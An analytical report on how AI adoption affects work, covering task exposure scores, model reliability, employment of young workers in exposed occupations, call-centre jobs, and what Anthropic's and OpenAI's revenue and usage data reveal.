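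Even when a tool works, the employer may not benefit from the time it saves. One executive found that staff were hiding that AI saved them ten hours a week because they wanted to spend the time walking their dogs. A law firm assistant whose letters had impressed two partners refused to explain how he used AI to write them. Managers may therefore underestimate what AI can already do in their companies, and reviewing usage records would only partly correct that.

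Employees can also pass the work of checking AI output to each other. Interviewees described "Claude grenades", long AI-written documents that take the sender a few seconds to produce but may take the recipient more than ten minutes to understand. In one case, somebody sent the IT team seven pages of instructions. The sender appears more productive, but the company as a whole may lose time.

The uses that interviewees valued most tended to involve reorganising people's jobs. At one construction company, project managers used to phone every site each morning and write up the progress for clients. An AI agent now does this, and the managers spend the time discussing more important problems with those clients. At a law firm where AI writes some first drafts, junior and senior lawyers review them together. If the juniors never learned to judge a draft, the firm would eventually have nobody to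 check the AI's work.

The study is useful for understanding why companies automate some tasks and abandon others, but it is poor evidence of how common each outcome is. Anthropic chose the companies for variety, not to represent the economy. All of them use Claude, so companies that tried it and gave up are missing. The percentages are shares of examples and aren't weighted by money, so a tool that saves one person an hour a month counts as much as one that replaces 100 contractors.

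Anthropic also benefits if people believe that AI raises output and causes few layoffs. The study includes many unflattering examples, so it isn't simply advertising. But managers who have bought a product may exaggerate its benefits and may be reluctant to tell the seller about jobs they plan to cut.

### Right once or right every time

A customer also needs to know whether a model that did a task correctly yesterday will do it correctly today. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 544 questions that most people find easy. One asks how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four, each with an original and three close variants.

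The five best of the 18 models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. They averaged only 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the variants in a group. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, at 92.4%, according to Faisal's *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (2026). Some of the smaller models did far worse, and the weakest was consistently right on fewer than a fifth of the groups.

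These scores probably overstate how often the models fail at simple questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models got it wrong at least once in four tries. Errors in visual perception also accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so a company that uses AI only for text should see fewer of these failures. However, most professional work is harder than these questions.

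The difference between a model that is right 97% of the time and one that is almost always right matters a lot to a buyer. If a model fills in 1,000 forms and gets 97% right, 30 are wrong. The company doesn't know which 30, so it has to check all 1,000. A model that got 90% right would leave more forms to correct but the same number to check. The company saves the checking time only when it trusts the model enough to stop looking at every form. Gradual improvements in reliability can therefore save little extra for years and then a lot.

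Errors also build up when a job has many steps. If each step succeeds 97% of the time, failures are independent and nobody catches mistakes along the way, a 20-step job succeeds only 54% of the time. In *Ops lead at Scale AI on using Claude Cowork & Codex*, the ops lead tells Asplund that agents similarly become much less reliable once they have to work across more than four or five connected systems. That is one user's impression, but many office processes involve at least that many systems.

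Customers need less consistency from a model when its work is easy to check. The five best models in Kelly and colleagues' test scored 100% when one success in four attempts was enough. A programmer with good tests can run the model four times and keep a repair that passes, but a lawyer would have to read all four drafts of a contract. At 90 minutes per draft, the reading would cost $480, three times as much as writing the contract by hand.

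## What task exposure studies predict

A customer can estimate whether AI would pay for itself on one task, but nobody can do this for every task in the economy. Economists use exposure scores instead, and organizations such as the OECD and the International Monetary Fund rely on them to describe which workers AI may affect. The scores are the closest thing to a public forecast of which work AI will affect first, although several researchers who make them warn against treating them as forecasts.

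### Scoring an occupation

The best-known scores come from Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI. Their test was whether a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, could at least halve the time a task takes without lowering the quality. They used three labels:

- E0: the model saves little time or lowers the quality.
- E1: the model alone can halve the time.
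- E2: the model can halve the time only with additional software built on top of it, such as a tool that searches a company's records.

GPT-4 labelled all 19,265 tasks then in O*NET. People labelled O*NET's broader work activities and some of the tasks. An E1 task counts as 1, an E2 task as 0.5 and an E0 task as 0. Core tasks get twice the weight of supplemental ones, so an occupation's exposure is

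$$\beta = \frac{\sum_i w_i e_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where $e_i$ is the value of task $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight. The table applies this to an invented office clerk at a heating company.

| Task | Label | Value | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write letters to customers | E1 | 1 | 2 |
| Summarise engineers' notes | E1 | 1 | 2 |
| Match invoices with orders | E2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Update customer records | E2 | 0.5 | 2 |
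| Schedule repair visits | E2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Greet visitors | E0 | 0 | 2 |
| Proofread price lists | E1 | 1 | 1 |
| Prepare monthly sales figures | E2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Sort the post | E0 | 0 | 1 |
| Take deposits to the bank | E0 | 0 | 1 |

The weighted values add up to 8.5 and the weights to 16, so the clerk's exposure is 0.53. If the weights matched the clerk's working hours and AI halved the time for every E1 and E2 task, it would save 37.5% of those hours. Without the extra software, it would save about 16%. The exposure score is not the share of working time AI could take over, and a lab that used it that way would probably overestimate its market.

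Eloundou and colleagues estimated that 80% of US workers were in occupations with at least 10% of their tasks exposed, and 19% were in occupations with at least half exposed. Better-paid occupations tended to have higher exposure scores, though many poorly paid ones also scored highly. About a third of workers in jobs that usually require a bachelor's degree were in occupations with a score above 0.5, compared with none of the workers in jobs that need the least preparation.

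The half weight for E2 tasks greatly affects these totals. Eloundou and colleagues chose it because somebody still has to invest in the extra software. According to the human labels, only 3% of workers are in occupations that are more than half exposed if E2 tasks count for nothing. If they count in full, up to 49% are. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, did the same calculation with GPT-4's labels and got between 5.5 million and 74.1 million workers. They argue that no data can settle which weight is right, because the choice depends on how much credit to give software that doesn't exist yet.

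The labels are also uncertain. GPT-4 and the human annotators agreed on only about 66% of tasks. When researchers later gave the same test to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5, the models agreed on 57% to 73% of labels, and average exposure ranged from 0.14 to 0.51 depending on the model. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026) cite this result in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* as a reason to check their own scores with several models.

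### Patents, abilities and conversations

Other researchers have measured exposure without asking anyone to estimate how long a task would take. Steele and Cruz (2026) describe two well-known examples in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*. For his 2020 measure, Michael Webb took verb-object pairs from the titles of AI patents and looked for similar pairs in O*NET's task descriptions, so a patent for inspecting pipes would raise the score of people who inspect pipes. Felten, Raj and Seamans (2021) asked 2,000 online workers whether each of ten uses of AI, such as translation and image recognition, could help with each of 52 human abilities. They then scored occupations by the abilities they need.

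A Microsoft study looked at what people do with AI. Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Working with AI* (the same title as Anthropic's later interview study), analysed 200,000 conversations with Microsoft's Copilot chatbot from January to September 2024. They matched each conversation to some of O*NET's 332 mid-level work activities and calculated

$$a = \sum_j \mathbf{1}[f_j \ge 0.05\%] \; c_j \, s_j \, w_j$$

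Here $f_j$ is activity $j$'s share of all Copilot use, and the bracket excludes activities with a share below 0.05%. $c_j$ is the share of conversations in which Copilot completed the task, $s_j$ is the share in which it could handle at least a moderate part of the activity, and $w_j$ is the activity's importance in the occupation. If writing makes up 30% of a job, and Copilot completes 80% of writing requests and can handle at least a moderate part of the activity in half of them, writing adds 0.12 to the score.

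In 2026, Anthropic published a stricter measure called observed exposure. A task counts only if its 2023 score is at least 0.5 and it appears often enough in work-related use of Claude. It gets full weight if people hand it over entirely and half weight if they do it together with Claude. Suppose the clerk's ten tasks take equal time, and people often use Claude to help with letters and notes and to handle invoices entirely. The clerk's observed exposure would be (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) / 10, or 20%, compared with 53% under the 2023 method.

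| Measure | What raises an occupation's score | High-ranking occupations | Relation to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eloundou and colleagues | AI could halve the time its tasks take | Telephone operators, telemarketers | Higher pay, higher score |
| Webb | Its tasks resemble AI patents | Wastewater treatment operators, civil engineering technicians | Higher pay, higher score |
| Felten, Raj and Seamans | It needs abilities that AI could help with | Genetic counsellors, financial examiners | The strongest link with pay |
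| Tomlinson and colleagues | People use Copilot successfully for its activities | Interpreters and translators, writers | Very weak |
| Anthropic | People use Claude for its tasks at work | Computer programmers, customer service representatives | Most exposed quarter earns 47% more than workers with no exposure |

(The first row's occupations and the pay relationships in the first three rows come from Steele and Cruz. For Eloundou and colleagues, they used a closely related score for how far AI could fully automate each task.)

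Webb's ranking differs from the others, which Steele and Cruz suggest is because inventors find it easier to patent robots and scientific instruments than software built on a language model. Several of the other measures agree fairly well. Eloundou and colleagues' scores have a correlation of 0.73 with the Copilot scores, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Steele and Cruz also found a close match between the 2023 scores and those of Felten, Raj and Seamans, even though one set came from rating tasks and the other from rating abilities.

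Much of this agreement could reflect whether a task needs a body. Almost any method gives dishwashers a score near zero and office clerks a higher one. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink scored how easily a lab could train AI to do each task. Across all tasks, their scores have a correlation of 0.91 with the 2023 scores. When they removed the tasks that need a body, the correlation fell to 0.38. With human labels in place of GPT-4's, it was slightly below zero. Exposure scores are therefore a good guide to whether AI can affect a job at all, but a much weaker guide to which desk jobs it will affect first, which is the choice labs face.

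The results on pay have a similar problem. Desk work usually pays better than physical work, so any measure that separates the two will tend to link exposure with high pay. The Copilot scores correlate with wages at only 0.13. Tomlinson and colleagues think earlier studies may have found a stronger link partly because they counted every occupation equally, however many people worked in it. Customer service representatives, for example, are numerous, poorly paid and highly exposed. Anthropic's 47% pay difference is between the most exposed workers and a group that includes cooks, bartenders and dishwashers, so it doesn't show that the best-paid desk jobs are the most exposed.

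### What the scores leave out

An exposure score measures only whether AI could save time on a task. It leaves out the cost of checking the work and the losses from missed errors, which also affect the customer's decision. The software fix and the contract in the earlier example could therefore both count as E1, although only the fix was worth handing over.

Exposure scores also leave out liability. In Eloundou and colleagues' data, authorising drug refills counts as fully exposed, which seems right as a measure of whether a model could speed it up. But Anthropic found no sign of people using Claude for it. This may be because a doctor has to take responsibility for the prescription, or only because clinics use other software.

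The half weight for E2 tasks is the only allowance for the cost of adoption, and it is the same whether connecting the software costs $1,000 or $10 million. The scores don't account for profit. Eloundou and colleagues found almost no relationship between an occupation's exposure and the number of people in it, so a high score is a poor indicator of market size. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) uses a set of scores in which mathematicians get the maximum of 1.000, despite their tiny wage bill.

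### Do better scores predict use better?

Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink have started to add some of the missing factors. They had Gemini 3.8 Flash score 17,951 tasks for how feasible it would be to train AI on them with reinforcement learning. Tasks that need a body, about 44% of the total, score zero. The model rates the rest from 1 to 10 on eight qualities, including how reliably a checker could judge the result, how cheaply a lab could simulate the workplace and how quickly feedback arrives. The average is then rescaled to run from 0 to 100.

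Data entry keyers score highest, at 76, followed by proofreaders and payroll clerks. Power plant operators and railway conductors score much higher than they did in the 2023 scores because they watch instruments and make decisions with clear results, though they produce little text. Chief executives and musicians score lower than they did because people disagree about what counts as good work in those jobs. If the scores are right, some workers whom existing studies treat as fairly safe could face automation once labs build simulations of their control rooms.

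But averaging the eight qualities understates the importance of verification. A task with the lowest rating for verification and 9 out of 10 for everything else would score 78, higher than data entry keyers. Yet a lab couldn't grade a model's attempts at that task well enough to train on them, however well it simulated the workplace. Averaging may be why mental health counsellors and family therapists score slightly above the median, although the scoring guide uses the outcomes of psychotherapy as its example of something professionals can't agree on. Multiplying the ratings, or setting a minimum for verification, would better fit how reinforcement learning works.

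*The atomic structure of work* (2026) uses an index in which a high risk to the business rules out automation, however capable the AI is. Four language models rate each activity for this risk and for AI's technical ability to do it. In *The Delegation Divide*, Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño (2026) rate how much of a task a person could hand over to an AI agent, and record whether the obstacle is physical or a matter of accountability, trust or access to systems. They estimate that agents could do at least part of the work in tasks that take up 35.2% of working time worldwide, but that tasks people could hand over completely take up only 2.5%. Complete handover is most common for tasks that take a person about 12 minutes.

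Despite the extra detail, Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink's ranking of occupations is close to the one from the 2023 scores, with a correlation of 0.93. The new ranking's correlation with observed AI use is lower, at 0.69. The researchers haven't yet tested their scores against what people use AI for, and name this as a next step.

Mouchel and colleagues tested how well exposure scores predict recorded use of Claude. They took pairs of tasks, one with recorded use and one without, and calculated how often a score ranked the used task higher. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The 2023 scores were right 77% of the time, but that figure is inflated because Anthropic's data exclude any task that those scores rate as impossible. Among the tasks they rate as feasible, the 2023 scores were right only 54% of the time. The average ratings of seven newer models did better, at 64% to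 67%.

The improvement came from using the newer models together rather than from telling them more about the work. Mouchel and colleagues also gave the models news and research about AI, along with facts about each workplace, such as how much accuracy matters and whether workers are responsible for other people's safety. These facts, which roughly stand in for liability and the cost of checking work, made the ranking of tasks slightly worse. Across whole occupations, they raised the correlation with Claude use from 0.60 to 0.66, but the 2023 scores had already reached 0.64. A version adjusted to fit Claude's records reached 0.69, which is less impressive because it had learned from the same kind of data.

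Nobody has yet shown that adding verifiability or cost to exposure scores makes them much better at predicting AI use. This is weak evidence against the idea that verifiability matters, because Claude's usage records count any use, including help with a first draft, and verifiability should matter most when a customer wants to hand over the whole task. *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026) makes a similar distinction. A usage record shows that somebody used AI for a task, but not that they rely on it.

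The older scores still work well for broader questions. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026), a study of European workplaces, found that exposure strongly predicts which workers use AI, although some people use it even in the least exposed occupations.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

If exposure leads to automation, employment should eventually fall in the occupations with the highest scores. The best-known evidence is "Canaries in the Coal Mine?", a study by three Stanford economists that uses records from ADP, which runs payroll for about one in six US workers. The latest revision came out in August 2026, and Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) summarize it in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*.

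Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations. In the other three-fifths it grew by about 10%. Dividing 0.89 by 1.10 gives 0.81, so young workers in exposed jobs are about 19% below where they would be if they had kept up. By the same measure the gap was 15% in July 2025. (The 16% that Tawil cited came from an earlier version of the study.)

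Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no widespread job losses across the economy. Employers seem to be hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, and in those that rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures. Employment has grown among experienced workers whose jobs depend more on knowledge gained through practice. Exposure scores can't show this difference, because a new programmer and one with 20 years' experience get the same score.

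Other researchers dispute how much of the gap AI explains. Steele and Cruz describe a study by Lambert and Schindler (2026), which used job postings and new hires in four countries and concluded that remote work better explains the fall in entry-level employment. Junior staff are more expensive to train when nobody is in the office. The two explanations are difficult to separate because the jobs that people can do from home are largely the ones that AI can help with (the correlation was 0.7). If exposure scores mostly separate desk work from physical work, anything that hurts young office workers will look like an effect of AI.

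Researchers also dispute the timing. As its title suggests, *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* dates the start of the decline too early for ChatGPT to be the cause. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026), Tucker, using US government data, found that hiring of young people in exposed industries fell immediately after ChatGPT's release, but that some of the trends may have begun earlier. Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that some differences appeared before AI was widely used, but reply that exposed young workers were back at roughly their pre-pandemic position by November 2022, so the later fall isn't just the end of a hiring boom.

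*Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026) argues that higher interest rates don't explain why entry-level hiring fell so much more than other hiring. The gap remains after excluding technology firms or adjusting for remote work. But it shrinks after accounting for education, and it is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. Estimates that allow for changes in each firm's overall hiring point in the same direction but depend more on the method. The paper presents its results as a description of what happened, not as proof that AI caused it.

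Studies of other outcomes are more reassuring. Johnston and Makridis found that employment rose in more exposed sectors up to 2024, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (2025) found that earnings rose notably in exposed occupations. A study of nearly 22,000 firms by the payments company Ramp and the workforce data company Revelio Labs found that the heaviest spenders on AI increased headcount by 10.2% over two years, mainly in entry-level roles. But those firms spent only $33 a month per employee on average. Steele and Cruz doubt that so little spending caused so much growth, and it seems at least as likely that growing firms buy more software.

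Anthropic found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers, and estimated that its method would detect a rise of about one percentage point. It also found that workers aged 22 to 25 had become 14% less likely to start a new job in an exposed occupation, though this result was only just statistically significant. Both findings can be true, because people who can't get a first job in an exposed occupation may stay at university or take different work, and so not be counted as unemployed workers from that occupation.

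AI has probably reduced hiring of young people in some exposed occupations, since the gap has kept growing and is largest where people use AI to automate work. How much of the 19% AI explains is still unclear. The exposure scores identify the occupations where young workers are struggling, but they would have poorly predicted job losses so far for most workers in those occupations.

### Call centres and the Philippines

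Call centres should be an easier test than the labour market as a whole, because their work is mostly talking and typing. Customer service representatives rank second on Anthropic's measure. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, found that worldwide call centre employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Employment had fallen year on year in each of the last eight quarters, after no such falls in the previous 62.

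A fall of 5.3% in almost three years is small for an occupation near the top of the rankings. But call centres had been growing for more than a decade, so the shortfall against that trend is larger. Revelio Labs builds its data from public professional profiles, so it may miss workers who have no profile or are slow to update theirs.

Outsourcing employment is still growing in the Philippines, one of the main places foreign companies send this work. The industry employed about 1.9 million people there in 2025 and earned $40 billion, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), which describes creating more entry-level jobs as the harder problem. *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* (Rogelberg, 2026) also reports rapid growth in overseas call centres.

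These reports don't necessarily contradict Revelio Labs. Its figure is a world total, which can fall while one country gains, and the Philippine figure includes IT and other office services as well as call centres. Low wages may also protect Filipino workers for a time. Suppose a call-centre agent answers eight queries an hour. At the average US pay of $22.40 an hour, each answer costs $2.80. At a hypothetical offshore rate of $6 an hour, it costs 75 cents. If AI costs $1 per query, including checking and mistakes, an employer would replace the American agent but keep the offshore one, and might move more work offshore. Once AI cost less than 75 cents per query, the offshore job would be at risk too, although the exposure score would be the same for both agents throughout.

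## What lab revenue and usage data show

Unlike exposure scores, which estimate what AI could do in an occupation, the labs' sales show what customers already pay for. Anthropic published detailed financial accounts for the first time in October 2026, and since 2025 it has also reported which tasks people bring to Claude. Software is by far the largest category in the usage data, and the accounts also suggest that it comes first. But these numbers also depend on how a lab charges for its models and counts their use, so they are easy to misread.

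### Who pays Anthropic

*看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, gives the fullest account of the revenue figures in Anthropic's share-sale filing. Revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.286 billion, 14 times as much as a year earlier. The filing's accounts divide this revenue by how customers pay.

| | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Payment by usage | $3.80 billion (83%) | $13.06 billion (80%) |
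| Subscriptions | $0.79 billion (17%) | $3.22 billion (20%) |

Customers who pay by usage buy tokens, the short pieces of text a model reads and writes, so their bills grow with the computing they use. Subscriptions include the Pro and Max plans for individuals and the Team and Enterprise plans for organisations. The accounts don't separate individual plans from organisational ones, but individual subscribers bring in less than 20% of revenue, and possibly far less.

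EMARKETER's *Anthropic files to go public, testing investor appetite for enterprise AI* reports a separate 80% figure, the share of Anthropic's business that comes from enterprise customers. This differs from the earlier figure because organisations also buy subscriptions and some individual developers presumably pay by usage.

More than 11,900 organisations each paid Anthropic at least $100,000 in the 12 months to September 30, 2026, up from about 950 a year before. Nearly 2,000 customers pay at least $1 million a year, according to *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026). Half of the Fortune 500 pay at least $100,000, but those companies spent less than 0.1% of their total expenses on Anthropic in the third quarter.

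Anthropic added third-quarter results to its prospectus on November 2. Nolan (2026) reports quarterly revenue of $17 billion in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, and 吕 (2026) gives a nine-month total of $33.2 billion in *Anthropic更新招股书*. The nine-month total is about 0.1% of the $30 trillion market that Anthropic reportedly planned to describe to investors. Revenue grew 47% over the quarter, down from 144% in the previous quarter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, suggests as possible reasons that customers disliked several Claude models and that OpenAI's competing model was impressive, and also mentions claims that use falls in summer.

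Some customers had also begun to object to their bills. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) quotes an AI consultant whose client accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. Such spending counts as revenue, but it isn't evidence that the work was worth automating.

### Spending with and without Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can plan a change to a program, write it, run the tests and fix what fails. In the third quarter of 2026, Claude Enterprise users who didn't use it spent less than $75 a month on average. The top 5% of those who did use it spent about 20 times as much, or up to about $1,500 a month. 华尔街见闻 and *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) both describe the $75 figure as an average per user.

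At these rates, five heavy users of Claude Code bring in about as much as 100 colleagues who don't use it. A heavy user costs an employer about $18,000 a year, or 12% of the average US software developer's pay. Each of the other colleagues costs less than $900 a year, under 2% of average pay in office and administrative support. For their heaviest users, some employers already pay more than the 8% of developers' pay that AI sellers were assumed to collect in the earlier estimate of what automating software work would be worth (20% of the saving on 40% of working time).

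But the filing compares the top 5% of users with an average. The top 5% of users of almost any service spend several times the average, so the factor of 20 partly reflects how Anthropic chose the groups. The summary at the top of 华尔街见闻's article omits "top 5%", which makes it sound as if everybody who uses Claude Code spends 20 times as much. The typical Claude Code user may well spend much more than a colleague who only chats with Claude, but these figures don't show how much more.

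Estimates of Claude Code's share of Anthropic's revenue are poor. In February 2026, Claude Code's sales were running at $2.5 billion a year and Anthropic's at $14 billion, according to AI Tool Briefing's *Anthropic's $965B IPO*, so Claude Code's share was about 18%. PitchBook (2026), a research firm for investors, also used the $2.5 billion figure and credited Claude Code with 54% of enterprise coding. AI Tool Briefing adds that Claude Code's share of revenue later rose to between 50% and 60%, but that range deserves little weight because it doesn't name the reports it relies on.

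Even a reliable revenue figure for Claude Code would differ from the revenue that comes from programming. Other companies build coding tools on Claude and pay by usage, which would make programming's true share of revenue higher. Some people also use Claude Code for other work, such as writing blog posts, which would make it lower.

Programmers also help Anthropic sell to businesses. According to its filing, developers and individual professionals usually try Claude first and then persuade their employers to buy it. Anthropic's sales and marketing costs, which include the computing it gives to free users, came to $3.8 billion in the first half of 2026. The company organises its research priorities, product plans and marketing around business use. High spending by programmers therefore influences which products Anthropic develops, as well as reflecting those it has already built.

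### OpenAI's business customers

OpenAI started from the opposite position, with hundreds of millions of chatbot users and relatively few business customers. Its revenue rose from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $13.07 billion in 2025, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*. At the start of 2026, it expected to earn 60% of its revenue from consumers and 40% from businesses, and to reach an even split by the end of the year.

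OpenAI's business revenue overtook its consumer revenue sooner than that. Its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, announced this in August, according to a short 凤凰网 item, *【网通社快报】OpenAI企业业务收入超预期 成为主要收入来源* (2026). In July alone, consumer revenue grew by 20% and business revenue by 32% (the item misprints the year as 2024). *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* (Blake, 2026) reports that businesses provided more than half of revenue in the third quarter and attributes this partly to coding agents.

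OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was about $10 billion, nearly 50% more than in the previous quarter, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. Business revenue doubled over the same period, according to GameBusiness.jp's *OpenAI、四半期売上高が初の100億ドル突破、年換算500億ドルに。企業向けAIが牽引* (2026). If businesses paid exactly half of the $10 billion, their spending rose from $2.5 billion to $5 billion and other revenue rose from about $4.2 billion to $5 billion, so businesses would account for roughly three-quarters of the growth.

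None of these reports gives a figure for coding or advertising. Coding agents helped OpenAI's business sales grow, but the published numbers don't show whether coding agents brought in a tenth of those sales or most of them. Advertising income is not evidence that ChatGPT has automated anyone's work, because advertisers pay to reach the people who use it.

Annualized revenue figures also depend on how they are calculated. GameBusiness.jp reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion, although a quarter with $10 billion of revenue implies only $40 billion. Companies usually calculate the annual rate from their latest month, which gives a higher figure than the full quarter does when sales are growing quickly. According to Blake, OpenAI had previously put the rate at about $70 billion, and different accounting explains part of the reduction.

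Anthropic earned $17 billion in the same quarter that OpenAI earned $10 billion, although far fewer people use Claude than ChatGPT. EMARKETER expected 5.4% of US internet users to use Claude weekly in 2026, compared with 30% for ChatGPT. A lab can evidently earn more from a relatively small number of users whose employers pay for a lot of computing than from a much larger audience.

### The price of Cursor

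SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, paid even more for a position in coding. In June 2026 it agreed to buy Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, in a deal valued at $60 billion (Dina, 2026, *SpaceX makes its $60bn Cursor takeover official*). The deal closed on August 14 (Nordqvist, 2026, *SpaceX completes all-stock Cursor acquisition at $60 billion implied value*).

Cursor's $60 billion price is modest compared with the roughly $250 billion a year that US employers pay software developers. An owner who wanted a 5% annual return on that price would need Cursor to make $3 billion a year in profit, which is a little over 1% of those wages.

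SpaceX may have been paying not only for future sales but also for Cursor's engineers, customers and experience of how programmers work with AI, all of which could help a lab train its own coding models. SpaceX also paid entirely in its own shares, days after a stock market debut that raised $75 billion, according to CBS News' *SpaceX to buy AI coding assistant Cursor for $60 billion*. A buyer whose shares investors value highly can more easily pay a high price in shares. The purchase is good evidence that one lab's owner expects coding to be very profitable, but weaker evidence of what customers will pay.

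### What people ask Claude to do

The Anthropic Economic Index measures the tasks Claude is used for rather than the money it brings in. Anthropic uses Claude to match samples of its traffic with O*NET's task descriptions, without showing researchers the individual conversations. One sample comes from the chat application, Claude.ai, and the other from the API, which companies use to build Claude into their own software. Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026) published the January edition, *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, and Anthropic published another edition in March.

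| | January report | March report |
|---|---|---|
| Dates of the sample | November 13–20, 2025 | February 5–12, 2026 |
| Software and mathematical tasks in chat | 34% | 35% |
| Software and mathematical tasks in the API | 46% | Higher |
| Personal use of chat | 35% | 42% |
| Augmentation in chat | 52% | Slightly higher |
| Automation in the API | About three-quarters | Much lower |

(The January report also gives 36% for chat and 52% for the API in a later chapter, so a difference of a few points between editions may mean little.)

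Fixing software errors was the most common single task in both samples in November, at 6% of chat conversations and 10% of API records. Office and administrative work was a distant second among categories of API tasks, at 13%, but its share had risen three percentage points since August 2025 as companies used Claude for email, invoices and scheduling. By February, the shares of API work devoted to finding and contacting potential customers and to monitoring financial markets had each at least doubled.

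People hand over entire tasks less often in chat than in the API. The share of chat conversations automated in this way rose from 41% in January 2025 to about 49% that August, then fell to 45% in November. Anthropic also found that API automation had fallen sharply by February while augmentation there had risen only slightly, so more API records must have fitted neither category.

The fall most likely reflects a change in what the API sample contains. Claude Code breaks a programming job into many small requests, and the Index treats each one as a separate record. A single request from the middle of a session may give little indication of whether a person is working alongside the agent or has left it to work alone. The fall is therefore poor evidence that businesses have become more cautious about automation.

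The June 2026 edition suggests that they haven't. Anthropic sampled conversations every day instead of for a single week, and rated on a scale from 1 to 5 how much Claude decided for itself. Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher than conversations in chat and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. About two-thirds of the difference came from people delegating more within the same kinds of task. When people produced a blog post, for example, the median conversation in chat or Cowork had 13 exchanges, while the median Claude Code session had one human request.

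In chat and Cowork, the kinds of output that users delegated most fully also tended to use the most tokens (correlation 0.68). If the same is true of customers who pay by usage, a lab earns more from work that is delegated more fully, which would give it a direct financial reason to build agents that need less human involvement.

### Wages behind the tasks

Anthropic also estimates the value of Claude's work from the pay of the occupations that normally do it. The average for chat was $47.90 an hour in the March report, down from $49.30. The average US job pays about $33.50 an hour, based on the Bureau of Labor Statistics' yearly figure divided by 2,080 hours. So people seem to use Claude for better-paid kinds of work, as the labs' incentives would suggest.

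Anthropic attributes the fall of $1.40 mainly to more questions about things like sports results and the weather, and to programming moving from chat to the API, where the average has risen since the first report. The fall therefore doesn't mean that companies have started to automate lower-paid work. The average is also based on the wages of occupations, not of Claude's users, so a student who asks for help with a programming exercise raises it as much as a professional developer with the same problem.

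The June edition compares wages with token use but doesn't give a new average. Work conversations in the best-paid third used about twice as many tokens as those in the worst-paid third. Marketing managers, for instance, earn about twice as much as editors, and conversations about their tasks used two and a half times as many tokens. The relationship is loose, however. Pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, but conversations about their tasks used a twentieth as many tokens.

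Users also choose more expensive models for better-paid tasks. In February, the share of API records that used Opus, then Anthropic's most capable class of model, was 2.8 percentage points higher for every extra $10 in the hourly wage. In chat, it was 1.5 points higher. This fits the earlier argument that better-paid work can bear a higher computing cost.

### Why usage is a poor measure of work

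Suppose software makes up a share $n$ of the tasks that customers give a model, and each software task uses $r$ times as many tokens as any other task. If every token costs the same, software's share of usage revenue is

$$R = \frac{nr}{nr + (1-n)}$$

A lab could earn most of its money from programming even if most of the tasks it helped with had nothing to do with software, because programming tasks can use more tokens. If 30% of tasks involve software, they bring in 30% of revenue when each uses as many tokens as other tasks, 56% at three times as many, and 81% at ten times as many. These ratios are plausible. In the June data, conversations that built an app used over three times as many tokens as the median conversation, while a typical explanation used about a fifth as many as the median.

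Counting API records has a similar flaw. If an agent makes 20 requests to repair one program, and Claude processes 20 invoices with one request each, half the records involve software even though 20 of the 21 jobs are office work.

Subscription revenue can understate use. In *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit*, the programmer Simon Willison calculates that over 30 days his coding agents used tokens worth $2,180 at usage prices, on two subscriptions that cost $200 together. He also notes that enterprise customers now pay the usage prices. A programmer at one of those companies could therefore do the same work with the same agents and produce almost 11 times as much revenue as a subscriber like Willison.

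Neither the accounts nor the Index shows whose work AI replaced. The accounts don't divide revenue by occupation, and people who aren't programmers may do software tasks. When the quality inspector at the chemical plant used Claude to write monitoring software, the Index would have recorded programming, even though the job that changed was inspection. Anthropic's five largest customers provide about a quarter of its revenue. If any of them build Claude into products for lawyers or accountants, the accounts don't show how much those professions use it.

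Some lab revenue doesn't come from people using AI to do their jobs. Anthropic attributes 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, to customers who broke its rules, according to Fried. Some outside experts believe much of it comes from distillation, in which a developer queries a model an enormous number of times and trains another model on the answers.

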